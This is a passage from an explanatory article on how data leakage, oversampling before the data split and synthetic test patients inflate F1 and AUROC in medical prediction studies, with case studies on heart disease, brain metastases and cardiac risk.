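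How much each change contributed is uncertain, partly because the answer depends on the order in which the changes are calculated. The changed mix adds 0.31 to the F1 of the corrected model but only 0.05 to the F1 of a nearly perfect one. Logistic regression gives some indication of the effect of deleting difficult people, because it fits one weight per feature and can't memorise individual records. The changed mix would raise its accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.73, but its published accuracy was 0.88. Most of that gain probably came from the deletions, or from artificial patients being more typical than real ones.

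Evidence from other datasets is mixed. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (2015) found that oversampling before the split inflated AUROC by up to 0.23 in small datasets but hardly at all in very large ones. That study used SMOTE without ENN, so its results also fit the view that ENN caused much of the inflation here. *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks* compared SMOTE-ENN before and after the split for three tree-based models that detect computer network attacks. Resampling before the split raised accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points and macro F1 by 0.14 to 0.17.

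### What the authors conceded and disputed

Iacobescu and colleagues concede that the near-perfect results for k-nearest neighbours "should not be retained as valid" and were an artefact of the original pipeline. They also agree that they confused "validation" with "testing", and now reserve the test set for a single final evaluation.

The reply is less direct about what went wrong. It describes the problem as ambiguous wording that let readers infer that resampling came before the split. But the class sizes in the 2024 paper show that the whole dataset was resampled. The training set would have contained about 197,500 healthy people, so balancing it would have produced at most that many heart disease records, whereas the paper lists 276,559.

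The authors reject the suggestion that the correction leaves the study without scientific content because, they say, the models' relative strength "remains stable and informative". This is true of five models in the corrected table, which keep their order by AUROC, but not of K-nearest neighbours, which the original paper recommended for clinical use and which fell from a virtual tie for first place to last. The table omits the support vector machine. The paper's main conclusion therefore no longer holds, but its less prominent finding that gradient boosting and random forests do well still does.

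Eltawil and colleagues also consider k = 2 suspiciously small for a dataset of this size and think it made the leakage worse. The original authors reply that no rule forbids a small k and that very local patterns can be clinically meaningful. They are right that k = 2 does not prove leakage, but they also argue that if leakage had favoured k = 2, the model would have scored implausibly well in the corrected analysis too. This reasoning is backwards, because an advantage that comes from leakage should disappear when the leakage is removed, and the score did fall. They also say that the corrected models use the same settings as the originals, so the new results show that k = 2 gives an F1 of 0.27 on clean data, but not that it is the best choice.

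The authors also dispute that SMOTE-ENN creates records nearly identical to test records. They argue that SMOTE only places points between existing patients, so a close match would be a coincidence. But to inflate the score, the synthetic records made from a test patient's data only have to be closer to that patient than the healthy people in the training data are.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested SMOTE on a widely used dataset of telecoms customers, where the task is to predict who will cancel. When SMOTE ran before the data were split into training and test sets, about 36% of the artificial training records were interpolations of test records, and F1 rose by 13.1 points on average across ten learning methods. Weighting the rarer class more heavily, which creates no artificial records, caused no comparable rise, so Roy attributes the increase to the way SMOTE constructs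 its records.

The 36% is enough to rebut the paper's objection, but the 13.1 points are harder to interpret. Splitting after SMOTE normally puts artificial records in the test set too, which would raise the share of cancelling customers there from 27% to 50%. For a model with recall and specificity of 0.75, that change alone would raise F1 from 0.61 to 0.75. Class weighting doesn't change that share, so comparing it with SMOTE can't separate the effect of leakage from the effect of prevalence.

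The authors have the better case on their neural network, which Eltawil and colleagues criticised them for training with mean squared error instead of the more usual cross-entropy. The authors tried both in the corrected analysis and report that F1 and AUROC were essentially unchanged. They agree that cross-entropy is the better choice for future work.

### What careful studies get from the survey

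Later studies that kept the test data separate report F1 scores well below 0.5. Tangprasert and colleagues used 301,717 records from the 2020 edition, 9% of them from people with heart disease, and created no artificial patients. Their best model had an F1 of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.836. Models trained without extra weight on heart disease cases had F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.18 in cross-validation, despite accuracies above 90%.

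In *Leakage-Safe Precision-Aware Dual-Branch FT-Transformer*, Islam, Datta and Akhter (2026) report an F1 of 0.43 and a recall of 0.59 on the 2024 edition. This implies a precision of about 0.34, so about two of every three flags are false alarms. They rate the 2024 heart disease paper, and two other studies that oversampled data from the same survey programme, as "likely not" free of leakage.

Balancing the classes may not have helped even when Iacobescu and colleagues did it correctly. Their 2024 paper criticised an earlier study of the 2021 survey for leaving the classes unbalanced. But that earlier study's logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.790 of their own corrected logistic regression and the 0.815 of their best corrected model. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

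## Brain metastases: an F1 of 0.84 that fell to 0.21 on another hospital's scans

The critics who corrected the preterm birth and heart disease results had to reconstruct other researchers' methods. Strotzer, Wagner and colleagues (2024) didn't have to, because in *Limited capability of MRI radiomics to predict primary tumor histology* they deliberately made the error themselves, by oversampling before the split. They also trained the same kind of model with oversampling after the split, then tested both versions on scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Oversampling before the split gave a macro F1 of 0.84 on the internal test and 0.21 on the outside scans, while oversampling after it gave 0.25 on both.

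### Reading a tumour's origin from a scan

A brain metastasis is a tumour that has spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Treatment depends on where the cancer started, and doctors usually need a biopsy to find out. Strotzer and colleagues tried to predict the origin from MRI scans with radiomics, a method that turns an image into hundreds or thousands of measurements of a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. In a 2025 review of the method, Demircioğlu compares these measurements to a patient's age, weight or haemoglobin level.

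The team had 1,634 metastases from 571 patients: 545 metastases from its own hospitals in Germany, 809 from the University of California San Francisco and 280 from Stanford. It calculated 2,528 measurements for each metastasis and used the 21 most useful in a random forest, a classifier that builds many decision trees, each from a random sample of the records, and combines their predictions. The model classified each metastasis into one of five groups: lung cancer, breast cancer, melanoma, colorectal cancer and everything else.

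The main results come from models trained on the German and San Francisco data and tested externally on Stanford's. The team tried 12 combinations of hospitals and chose this one partly because it had the highest external F1, so its external scores may be slightly too high. In the correct versions, 20% of the metastases from the training hospitals formed an internal test set, and no patient had metastases in both the training and internal test sets.

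| Macro F1 | Cross-validation | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Random copies, after the split | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SMOTE, after the split | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Random copies, before the split | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| SMOTE, before the split | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

A rule that classified every metastasis as lung cancer, the largest group, would have a macro F1 of 0.12 on the correct internal test and 0.16 at Stanford. The correctly tested models therefore learned only a little. At Stanford, all five models had accuracies between 0.40 and 0.56, below the 0.64 that the lung cancer rule would have had.

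### How copying records produced the 0.84

The training hospitals had 569 lung cancer metastases, so for random oversampling the team copied records in the other four groups until each also had 569. Class counts published by Strotzer and colleagues imply that the colorectal group started with about 50. Each colorectal metastasis then appeared 11 or 12 times on average, and a random 80/20 split almost always puts at least one copy in the training set.

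The next table shows recall for each group with random copying.

| Group | Internal test, copied after the split | Internal test, copied before the split | Stanford, copied before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Melanoma | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Other cancers | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Breast cancer | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Lung cancer | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Recall rose most for colorectal cancer, which had the most copies, and did not rise for lung cancer, which had none. The three groups in between each had roughly 200 to 300 real metastases. When copying expands a group of that size to 569 records, 70% to 90% of its test records have an exact copy in the training data. A model that correctly classified all of those test records, and did as badly on the rest as the correctly trained model, would have a recall of about 0.74 to 0.90. The actual values,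 0.82 to 0.85, fall within that range, so memorised copies are enough to explain them.

SMOTE before the split gave a lower score, 0.75, probably because its artificial records lie near real ones but rarely match them exactly.

Oversampling before the split also made the five groups in the internal test equal in size, which can change macro F1 by itself. But a group's recall does not depend on its size, and average recall also rose from 0.25 to 0.84.

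A second side effect of the incorrect split is harder to rule out. Some test metastases probably had neighbours from the same brain in the training set, because the split cannot have kept each patient's records together. If it had, copies of a metastasis would have stayed in the same set. Lung cancer allows a rough check, since its records had no copies but could have such neighbours. Its recall was slightly lower than after the correct split, which suggests that the neighbours did little to raise recall. The check is imperfect because the model also labelled a smaller share of tumours as lung cancer, which lowers recall.

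### Inflated cross-validation in the correct versions

The models trained on data oversampled after the split also have suspicious scores. Their F1 was 0.81 to 0.84 in cross-validation but only 0.25 to 0.28 on the internal test, although both sets of patients came from the same hospitals.

The likely cause is how the training data were split for cross-validation. Strotzer and colleagues correctly set aside the internal test set before oversampling the remaining 1,083 records to 2,275. They used five-fold cross-validation for all training steps, and their flowchart puts oversampling before classifier training. If they divided the 2,275 records into folds, copies of the same metastasis ended up in different folds, and each model was tested partly on records it had already seen. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether oversampling came before the division into folds, but the results without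 oversampling support this reading. That model had a much smaller gap, with an F1 of 0.26 in cross-validation and 0.20 on the internal test.

To avoid the leak, researchers must divide the original records into folds before oversampling, then oversample only the four training folds in each round. *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets* (Santos, Soares and colleagues, 2018) described oversampling the entire dataset before cross-validation as a frequent flaw. Strotzer and colleagues seem to have avoided this flaw with the test set but repeated it in the cross-validation within their training data.

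Their final test scores are still valid, because the internal test patients took no part in the cross-validation. But the leak may have led them to choose worse models, because they used cross-validated F1 to choose the classifier and its settings, and this score favours models that memorise when copies appear in both the training and validation folds. The search chose a forest of 100 trees that considered up to six measurements at each branch when they didn't oversample, and 500 or 1,000 trees and two measurements when they did.

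The leak may also have affected the team's check of whether its models had learned anything. The researchers shuffled the cancer labels 100 times and found that every model did better in cross-validation with the real labels than with shuffled ones (p < 0.01). If they shuffled the labels after oversampling, copies of the same tumour would have received different labels, so memorising one copy would no longer have helped a model classify the others. A model that had only memorised copies could therefore have passed the check.

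Cross-validation can also overstate performance without oversampling. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, compared validation methods on 32 radiomic datasets, developing models on half of each dataset and testing them on the other half. With five folds, the best of many models had an average F1 of 0.73 in cross-validation but 0.65 on the other half of the patients. The gap reached 0.13 in the worst variant. It nearly disappeared when Demircioğlu scored the chosen model on held-out patients or used nested cross-validation, in which an inner set of folds selects the model and an outer set tests it.

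On 110 datasets with fewer features than patients, the same shortcut raised F1 by only about 0.02. Radiomic datasets are more vulnerable because they tend to have few patients and many measurements that are weakly linked to the outcome, so some combination of measurements is likely to fit the folds by chance.

Choosing features before making the folds causes a similar problem. In *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026) had 1,284 features for 60 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. When they chose features using all 60 patients, AUROC for models that included radiomics was 8 to 9% too high for predicting death within six months and 14 to 27% too high for death within a year. The one-year outcome was also harder to predict. When they chose features inside each training fold,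 the radiomics model had an AUROC of 0.59 for one year and 0.82 for six months.

### The same error in 15 other datasets

In *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2024) measured the bias on 15 public radiomic datasets with 51 to 922 records each, which gives a better estimate of its usual size than one study of brain metastases can. Demircioğlu repeated five-fold cross-validation 30 times with resampling confined to the training folds, and did the same with the whole dataset resampled beforehand. The bias is the difference in performance between the best models from the two procedures.

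| Measure | Largest bias, methods that add records | Largest bias, undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.34 | +0.04 |
| Recall | +0.33 | |
| Specificity | +0.37 | |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.31 | |
| Brier score (lower is better) | −0.18 | −0.04 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1. The paper's abstract swaps the figures for specificity and balanced accuracy. Only the version in the table is possible, because balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so its bias cannot be larger than both of theirs.

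Demircioğlu did not measure F1 but expected it to show a similar bias. Strotzer and colleagues' results are consistent with the AUROC figure. Oversampling before the split raised their internal AUROC from 0.65 to 0.97 with random copies and from 0.63 to 0.93 with SMOTE.

Undersampling caused little bias because it deletes records and creates none from the test patients. Among the oversampling methods, the bias depended mainly on class imbalance, because a more imbalanced dataset needs more artificial records. AUROC rose by roughly 0.10 for each one-unit increase in the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. Two variants of SMOTE were highly biased even on balanced data, because they add artificial records regardless of the class ratio.

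In a simulation with random features and random labels, where no model can do better than chance, applying SMOTE before splitting the data produced AUROCs of up to 0.90. The number of records made little difference. This seems to conflict with the 2015 finding that the bias almost vanishes in very large datasets, but Demircioğlu deliberately used a classifier flexible enough to memorise individual records. A simpler model would gain less from near-copies in a large dataset.

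The rule of thumb gives a rough correction for published results. Hinzpeter and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting prostate cancer bone metastases that radiologists could not see on CT scans. They described oversampling before splitting the data, and their larger class was about 2.3 times the size of the smaller. Demircioğlu estimates that the real AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.70. The rule fails when imbalance is extreme, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. In a study of thyroid cancer with 212 lung metastases among 9,738 patients, oversampling gave an AUROC of 0.99 and undersampling gave 0.85, a difference of only 0.14.

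Demircioğlu also read 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that mentioned resampling and found that five (15%) very probably contained the error, compared with the 37% that Intharah and colleagues estimated across fields. The two teams sampled different literature. Specialists don't always make the order clear either. Intharah and colleagues checked 71 papers on SMOTE methods and found that researchers stated they had resampled only the training data in 34 and did not specify in 36.

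### What a fall on outside data can mean

External validation is a strong test for an inflated score because the training data contains no copies of the outside patients. A large fall in F1 shows that the internal score does not carry over to the new hospital, but the fall can have several causes.

Unlike the training scans, Stanford's came as 8-bit images, which may have lost some detail. Stanford also used different scanning protocols from the German hospitals. Lung cancer accounted for 64% of the metastases at Stanford, against 42% in the correct internal test, while only seven came from colorectal cancer and five from melanoma. Because macro F1 counts each group equally, those 12 metastases determined two-fifths of the external score.

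These differences are unlikely to explain why the F1 of Strotzer and colleagues' model with the error fell from 0.84 to 0.21, because the correctly split models went through the same change of hospital and their scores barely changed. The internal tests are even more direct evidence, because changing the order of splitting and copying raised F1 from 0.25 to 0.84 without using any Stanford data.

The study does not show that moving to another hospital is harmless, because a score of 0.25 can't fall much further. A model that could identify the cancers might have done much worse at Stanford. Small differences between the external scores are also weak evidence, because the confidence intervals of all five models overlap. The F1 without oversampling rose from 0.20 to 0.26, and more than half of that rise came from a higher F1 for lung cancer, which was more common at Stanford.

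In Strotzer and colleagues' own results, a correctly separated internal test exposed the inflation as clearly as the external data did, which contradicts their claim that improper splitting is "a problem only discernible through external validation". External validation matters more to readers who cannot check how a study split its data.

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned to recognise the hospitals in its training data. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that this can happen when training and test data mix several centres and one centre has more patients with the disease. The model can then use a scanner's signature as a clue to the diagnosis, and it scores well until it is tested on scans from a new centre. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a public collection of brain scans in which almost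 all the images without a tumour come from one source. Testing on a hospital left out of training would remove that clue, which splitting by patient would not. External validation is therefore useful even when the data contain no copied records.

Outside data can also be less independent than they look, because public collections reuse each other's images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 of the 1,600 test images in one popular brain tumour collection to an older public dataset. A team that trained a model on the older dataset and used the newer one as an external test could be testing it on some of the same patients.

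### Patients on both sides of the split

Recent imaging studies have found the same kind of inflation without oversampling. An MRI examination produces many slices, and researchers who split the data by image instead of by patient put slices of the same brain in both training and test sets. In one collection, 95.5% of the 201 traceable test images had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Deleting duplicates doesn't solve this. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found no exact duplicates in the older dataset, but many very similar slices from the same patients.

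The effect of leakage varies widely. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when they split the data by person instead of by slice. For brain tumours, *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) estimates that leakage inflated accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points. A visible tumour is probably easier to classify from a single slice than Alzheimer's disease, so recognising the patient adds less to a model's accuracy. Leakage could raise the brain metastasis models' scores much more, because they could barely identify the cancers without it.

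The brain tumour estimate replaced an earlier one by the same researchers, which put the inflation below half a point. The earlier estimate compared test images that had leaked into training with test images that had not, but the two groups also came from different sources. The new estimate came from training the same models on the same images, split in two different ways. When the split removed the overlap, accuracy fell for images that had previously had a copy or another slice from the same patient in the training data, and changed little on average for images that had neither.

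Reviews differ on how common leakage is in brain imaging. The Alzheimer's review found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible results. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a 2026 review, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, based on the data handling and splits described in each paper. Such a rating can miss leaks at later steps. Strotzer and colleagues describe a careful split by patient for their correct models, but those models' cross-validation scores were still more than 0.5 above their test scores.

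## Cardiac risk: training and testing on generated patients

In the preterm birth, heart disease and brain metastasis studies, artificial records raised F1 by entering the test data or by carrying information about test patients into training. Cabodevila, Gamallo-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cardiac Risk Prediction Using Data Generation Techniques*, added synthetic patients only to the training data and tested on real ones. The F1 of their best model rose from 0.64 to 0.72. This gain is believable, although the paper does not rule out one way that information about test patients could have leaked into training. Other researchers put synthetic patients in the test data too, which makes their scores much harder to interpret.

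### The patients and the outcome

The data come from a cardiac rehabilitation programme at a university hospital in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. Patients in the programme had already had a cardiovascular event or were at high risk of heart disease. The database covers 3,211 people, but only 811 had the exercise test results the study needed from both the start and the end of the programme. The tests measured peak oxygen consumption, power in watts, energy use relative to rest, and how long the patient could exercise.

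The study counted patients who improved by at least 15% on any of the four measures as no longer at risk, and all others as still at risk. "Cardiac risk" here therefore means a lack of improvement in fitness, not a later heart attack. A patient with only one measure recorded at both times had fewer chances to count as improved than a patient with all four. The team wanted to predict the outcome without the final exercise test, which can trigger a cardiac event in high-risk patients.

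The paper calls the classes imbalanced but doesn't report their sizes. They can be worked out from the F1 and weighted F1 scores, which match, to four decimal places, a test set of 167 patients with 66 at risk. That is a prevalence of 40%, much higher than the 5% in the stroke data. Flagging every patient as at risk would give an F1 of 0.57.

### How a generator makes a patient

A generative model learns from all its training patients which values tend to occur together, then draws new patients from that learned distribution. SMOTE, by contrast, creates each new patient from only two existing ones.

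Cabodevila and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a patient's record into 64 numbers, and the decoder turns 64 numbers back into a record. Both also receive the patient's label, "at risk" or "not at risk". The encoder gives each number a mean and a spread, so a patient occupies a small cloud instead of a single point. Training minimises

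loss = reconstruction error + β × distance of the clouds from a standard bell curve

The reconstruction error is small if the decoder can restore the original patient. The other term, weighted by β, packs the clouds closely around zero so that points between real patients also decode into plausible records. The team added another term that keeps similar patients close together. The decoder creates an at-risk patient from 64 random numbers drawn from the bell curve and the label "at risk".

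A record made this way can combine traits that no two neighbouring patients share. The decoder also always picks a valid category for each variable, which avoids SMOTE's fractional values for yes-or-no variables. But the generator can learn a wrong pattern from a few hundred patients and repeat it in every record.

The Spanish team combined both methods. It encoded each real patient as 64 numbers, applied SMOTE to these codes, and decoded the results, so each synthetic patient was still derived from two real ones.

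Because the outcome follows a fixed rule, the team could check whether synthetic patients were labelled correctly. All the patients from its main generator were. CTGAN is a widely used generator in which one network produces records and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Only 25% of the patients it labelled as at risk met the definition.

### What the synthetic patients changed

The team had 533 real training records. It added synthetic ones to double the training set to 1,066 or increase it fivefold to 2,665, and kept the class proportions the same. It left the validation and test sets unchanged, so every test record was real. The table shows F1 for at-risk patients with the main generator. TabNet and TabTransformer are neural networks for tabular data.

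| Classifier | Real records only | Doubled | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| TabNet | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| TabTransformer | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The two neural networks do about as well as a rule that flags every patient, so their gains have little practical value. For XGBoost, the scores imply that the number of at-risk patients found rose from 43 to 49 of 66, while false alarms fell from 25 to 22. It flagged 71 patients instead of 68, but a lower threshold alone would have added false alarms, so the model must have become slightly better at telling at-risk patients from the rest.

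The improvement still amounts to only nine fewer errors among 167 patients. On a test this small, an F1 of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.09. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than this interval implies, but the paper reports no intervals and uses a single split. The 0.72 is also the best XGBoost result from 14 enlarged training sets, so chance probably raised it somewhat.

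The other results make pure luck less likely. The team tested every combination of four versions of its generator, two sizes and four classifiers, and 29 of the 32 combinations beat training on real records alone. With three existing generators, only 5 of 24 combinations did. But all of these comparisons use the same 167 test patients, so they are far from independent.

The paper describes enlarging the training set after the split, but does not specify whether the generator was trained only on training patients. If it was trained on all 811 patients, some synthetic training patients could have been generated from test patients, which is the leak already seen with SMOTE. A large leak seems less likely because the gain was small and enlarging the training set fivefold helped XGBoost less than doubling it did, but a small leak is still possible.

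A sentence in the methods stating which patients the generator learned from would have settled this. *Modeling of longitudinal immune profiles reveals distinct immunogenic signatures*, a 2026 study of Covid-19 vaccination in people with HIV, specifies that its generator learned only from the training patients in each round of cross-validation. In that study, random forests trained entirely on synthetic patients had an F1 of 0.955 on real patients, compared with 0.97 for forests trained on real patients.

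### When extra patients can raise F1

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues worked out when synthetic cases of the rarer class can raise best-threshold F1, the highest F1 a model can reach at any threshold. This score depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding synthetic cases gives the rarer class more weight in training, but introduces errors if those cases differ from real patients.

If the model can already learn the ideal ranking from the original data, the extra weight changes its predicted risks but not the ranking it is aiming for. More records can then help only by reducing random error. A larger gain is possible when the model is too limited to learn the ranking from imbalanced data but could learn it from balanced data. Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

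gain in F1 ≥ (F_best − A) − approximation error − sampling error − synthetic error

F_best is the F1 of a perfect ranking, and A is a level that the model can't exceed without the synthetic cases because the imbalance is too severe. A gain is guaranteed if the gap between them is larger than the three errors together. The approximation error is small if the model is flexible enough to learn a good ranking from balanced classes, and the sampling error is small if there are many real patients. The last error is

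synthetic error = K × w × ε / p

where w is the synthetic share of the training data, ε is the distance between the synthetic and real patients of the rarer class, p is the prevalence, and K is a constant that depends on the model.

Because the error term is divided by p, imperfect generators are risky for rare diseases. Balancing 50 sick and 950 healthy patients takes 900 synthetic ones, so w is 0.47 and w/p is 9.5. Balancing 400 sick and 600 healthy patients takes 200, so w is 0.17 and w/p is 0.42. With the same K and ε, the error term is about 23 times larger for the rarer disease. ε would probably be larger too, because the generator has only 50 sick patients to learn from. However, the formula gives a worst case, and a model can improve even when the guarantee fails.

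In simulations with 5% prevalence, adding synthetic cases considerably raised the F1 of logistic regression at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but adjusting the original model's threshold worked about as well. For a neural network, SMOTE and simple copying helped even after threshold adjustment, most clearly in moderate amounts.

Cabodevila and colleagues kept the class shares constant, so a change in class weight can't explain their gain. The remaining explanation in this theory is a reduction in random error, which is plausible with only 533 real training records. Two larger projects fit this explanation. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports modest gains on four prediction tasks from adding synthetic records to real ones, and recommends this when real data are limited. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that adding synthetic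 records did not improve prediction of kidney disease.

### Four combinations of training and test data

Researchers can train and test on real or synthetic patients, and a high F1 means something different in each case.

| Trained on | Tested on | What a high F1 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | The model works on patients like those in the test, if nothing leaked |
| Synthetic | Real | The synthetic records kept what the model needed to learn, if the generator never saw the test patients |
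| Real | Synthetic | Patterns the model learned from real patients also exist in the synthetic ones |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | The model learned the generator's version of the disease |

Only tests on real patients measure how well a model would do in a clinic. Cabodevila and colleagues trained on a mixture of real and generated patients but tested on real ones, so their F1 score measures this.

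Demuth, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis*, tried all four combinations. They made a synthetic "avatar" of each patient in two drug trials by sampling among the patient's nearest neighbours. Random forests then predicted who would have a relapse or new activity on brain scans. The study reports AUROC and accuracy, not F1. These are the AUROCs with the generator's default settings.

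| Trained on | Tested on | Relapse, CLARITY trial | Scan activity, CLARITY | Relapse, ADVANCE trial | Scan activity, ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | Real | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Real | Synthetic | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

In CLARITY, relapses were barely predictable in real patients, but the synthetic results alone would make the model look useful. Demuth and colleagues conclude that their generator simplified the data. It narrowed the distributions, pulled unusual patients towards the centre and made common categories even more common. In ADVANCE, the average number of active brain lesions at two years was 0.47 in the real data and 0.14 in the synthetic data.

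The team also suggests that training on these smoother data helped models predict real outcomes, since the AUROC for relapse in CLARITY rose from 0.57 to 0.73 on real patients. Leakage could also explain the rise. Every patient in the trial had an avatar, so a model trained on avatars had probably learned from versions of the real patients it was tested on.

### Why a synthetic test can be too easy

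An invented example shows how narrowing the spread of values within each group raises F1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are sick. A blood marker is normally distributed in both groups, with an average of 40 in healthy people and 60 in sick people, and a standard deviation of 10 in each. A model flags everyone above 50. A generator reproduces both averages and the prevalence, but makes the marker vary too little within each group.

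| Standard deviation in each group | Sick people found | False alarms | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (real patients) | 84 | 143 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 89 | 95 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 98 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The model and its threshold are the same in every row. F1 rises because the generator produces fewer sick patients with low values and fewer healthy patients with high values, and these are the patients the model gets wrong. Recalculating F1 for the real prevalence can't correct this, because the prevalence is already correct. AUROC also rises, even though it doesn't depend on prevalence.

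Synthetic test sets may also contain few patients with rare diagnoses, the patients for whom a doctor would most want help. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing generators of diagnosis codes do poorly on uncommon codes.

Drawing training and test patients from the same generator can also inflate scores. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained models on synthetic data and tested them on both synthetic and real data. For a prostate cancer registry, the average score was 0.88 on synthetic patients and 0.71 on real ones. The researchers call this a form of data leakage. A generator that has memorised quirks of its own training data reproduces them in both the training and test sets, so a model that learns those quirks scores higher on the synthetic test set.

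Testing on synthetic data doesn't always inflate the score. With Covid-19 records, the score was 0.83 on synthetic data and 0.91 on real data, and with census data the two scores agreed. Synthetic tests can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. For the prostate cancer data, logistic regression was the best of seven methods on real patients but ranked fourth on synthetic ones.

Their advice to users begins with "Do not treat synthetic data like it is real". They recommend running the generator several times from different random starts, then training on one synthetic dataset and testing on the others, because separate runs are less likely to share the same quirks. With 20 datasets, this gave an average score of 0.72 across five data sources, close to the 0.74 on real data. Testing on the same synthetic dataset used for training gave 0.84. The method can't remove errors that all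 the runs share.

### The case for synthetic test patients

Two of the same researchers also argue, in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), that real test data can be a worse choice than synthetic data. If a test set has only ten sick patients from some minority group and the model's true recall is 0.80, the measured recall will typically be off by about 0.13 through chance alone. Their method trains a generator on the real test set and uses it to produce many more patients from the small group. This replaces much of the random error with the generator's own error, which makes the estimate better if the generator is accurate enough.

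In their experiments, synthetic patients usually gave more accurate estimates of performance than the real test set alone. For groups defined by two traits at once, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 with synthetic patients and 20.3 with the real test set alone. They also adjusted US cancer data to resemble UK patients, using a few known characteristics of the UK group. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.26 for the unadjusted US test set. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) analyzes the same idea theoretically for small, fixed test sets.

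This use is consistent with the warning because the model is trained on other data, not on the generator's output, so it can't pick up the generator's quirks. But the generator creates patients for the small group partly from what it has learned about everyone else. If a disease looks different in that group and the test set has too few cases to show it, the synthetic patients will have the majority's version of the disease. The researchers warn that the method may fail when only a handful of real cases exist.

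Synthetic records also have practical advantages. Hospitals can rarely publish real charts, and these contain only what clinicians wrote down, so a model that notices a missed diagnosis may be marked wrong. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) introduces an open set of synthetic records with known correct answers. Physicians distinguished these from real charts only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that individual charts look realistic, but not that rare diseases and unusual combinations occur at realistic rates.

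The best of ten language models had a severity-weighted F1 of 0.73 for reconstructing patients' lists of medical problems. On a matched subset, seven physicians did equally well on average, and the best physician reached 0.89. Testing physicians on the same records shows how hard the synthetic test is, which makes the model's score easier to interpret.

### Language models on both kinds of record

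Direct comparisons suggest that synthetic medical text is often easier than real text, though not always. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (2026) tested seven language models on breast cancer reports. Their accuracy was 94% to 99% on synthetic reports, while their recall on real ones was 62% to 88%. The paper calls the difference a "reality gap", but part of it comes from comparing different measures, since accuracy also counts fields a model correctly leaves empty. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of reports, so the synthetic reports were a good guide to which model was best.

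*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. A model trained on real clinic letters had a micro F1 of 0.78 on real letters but 0.51 on synthetic ones. A low score on synthetic records can therefore just mean that they are written differently from the records the model was trained on.

Models tested on records from Synthea, a program that simulates patients from explicit disease rules and public health statistics, have scored both very high and very low. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), every method tested, including plain logistic regression, had a nearly perfect AUROC for stroke and lung cancer on Synthea records. The researchers present this as an "upper-bound sanity check", not as evidence about real patients. In *EHRStruct* (2025),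 Yang, Zhao and Shen gave 20 language models questions about Synthea records and real intensive care records. Without examples or extra training, the best model predicted death in the Synthea records with a balanced accuracy of only 59%, where guessing gives 50%. They report very similar patterns on the real records.

The tasks differ, but the methods with nearly perfect scores probably scored higher than the language models because they had learned from other Synthea patients and could recover the program's rules. The language models had only general medical knowledge, which helped little in predicting what the program would do.

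## Ovarian cancer: what balancing the classes does to predicted risks

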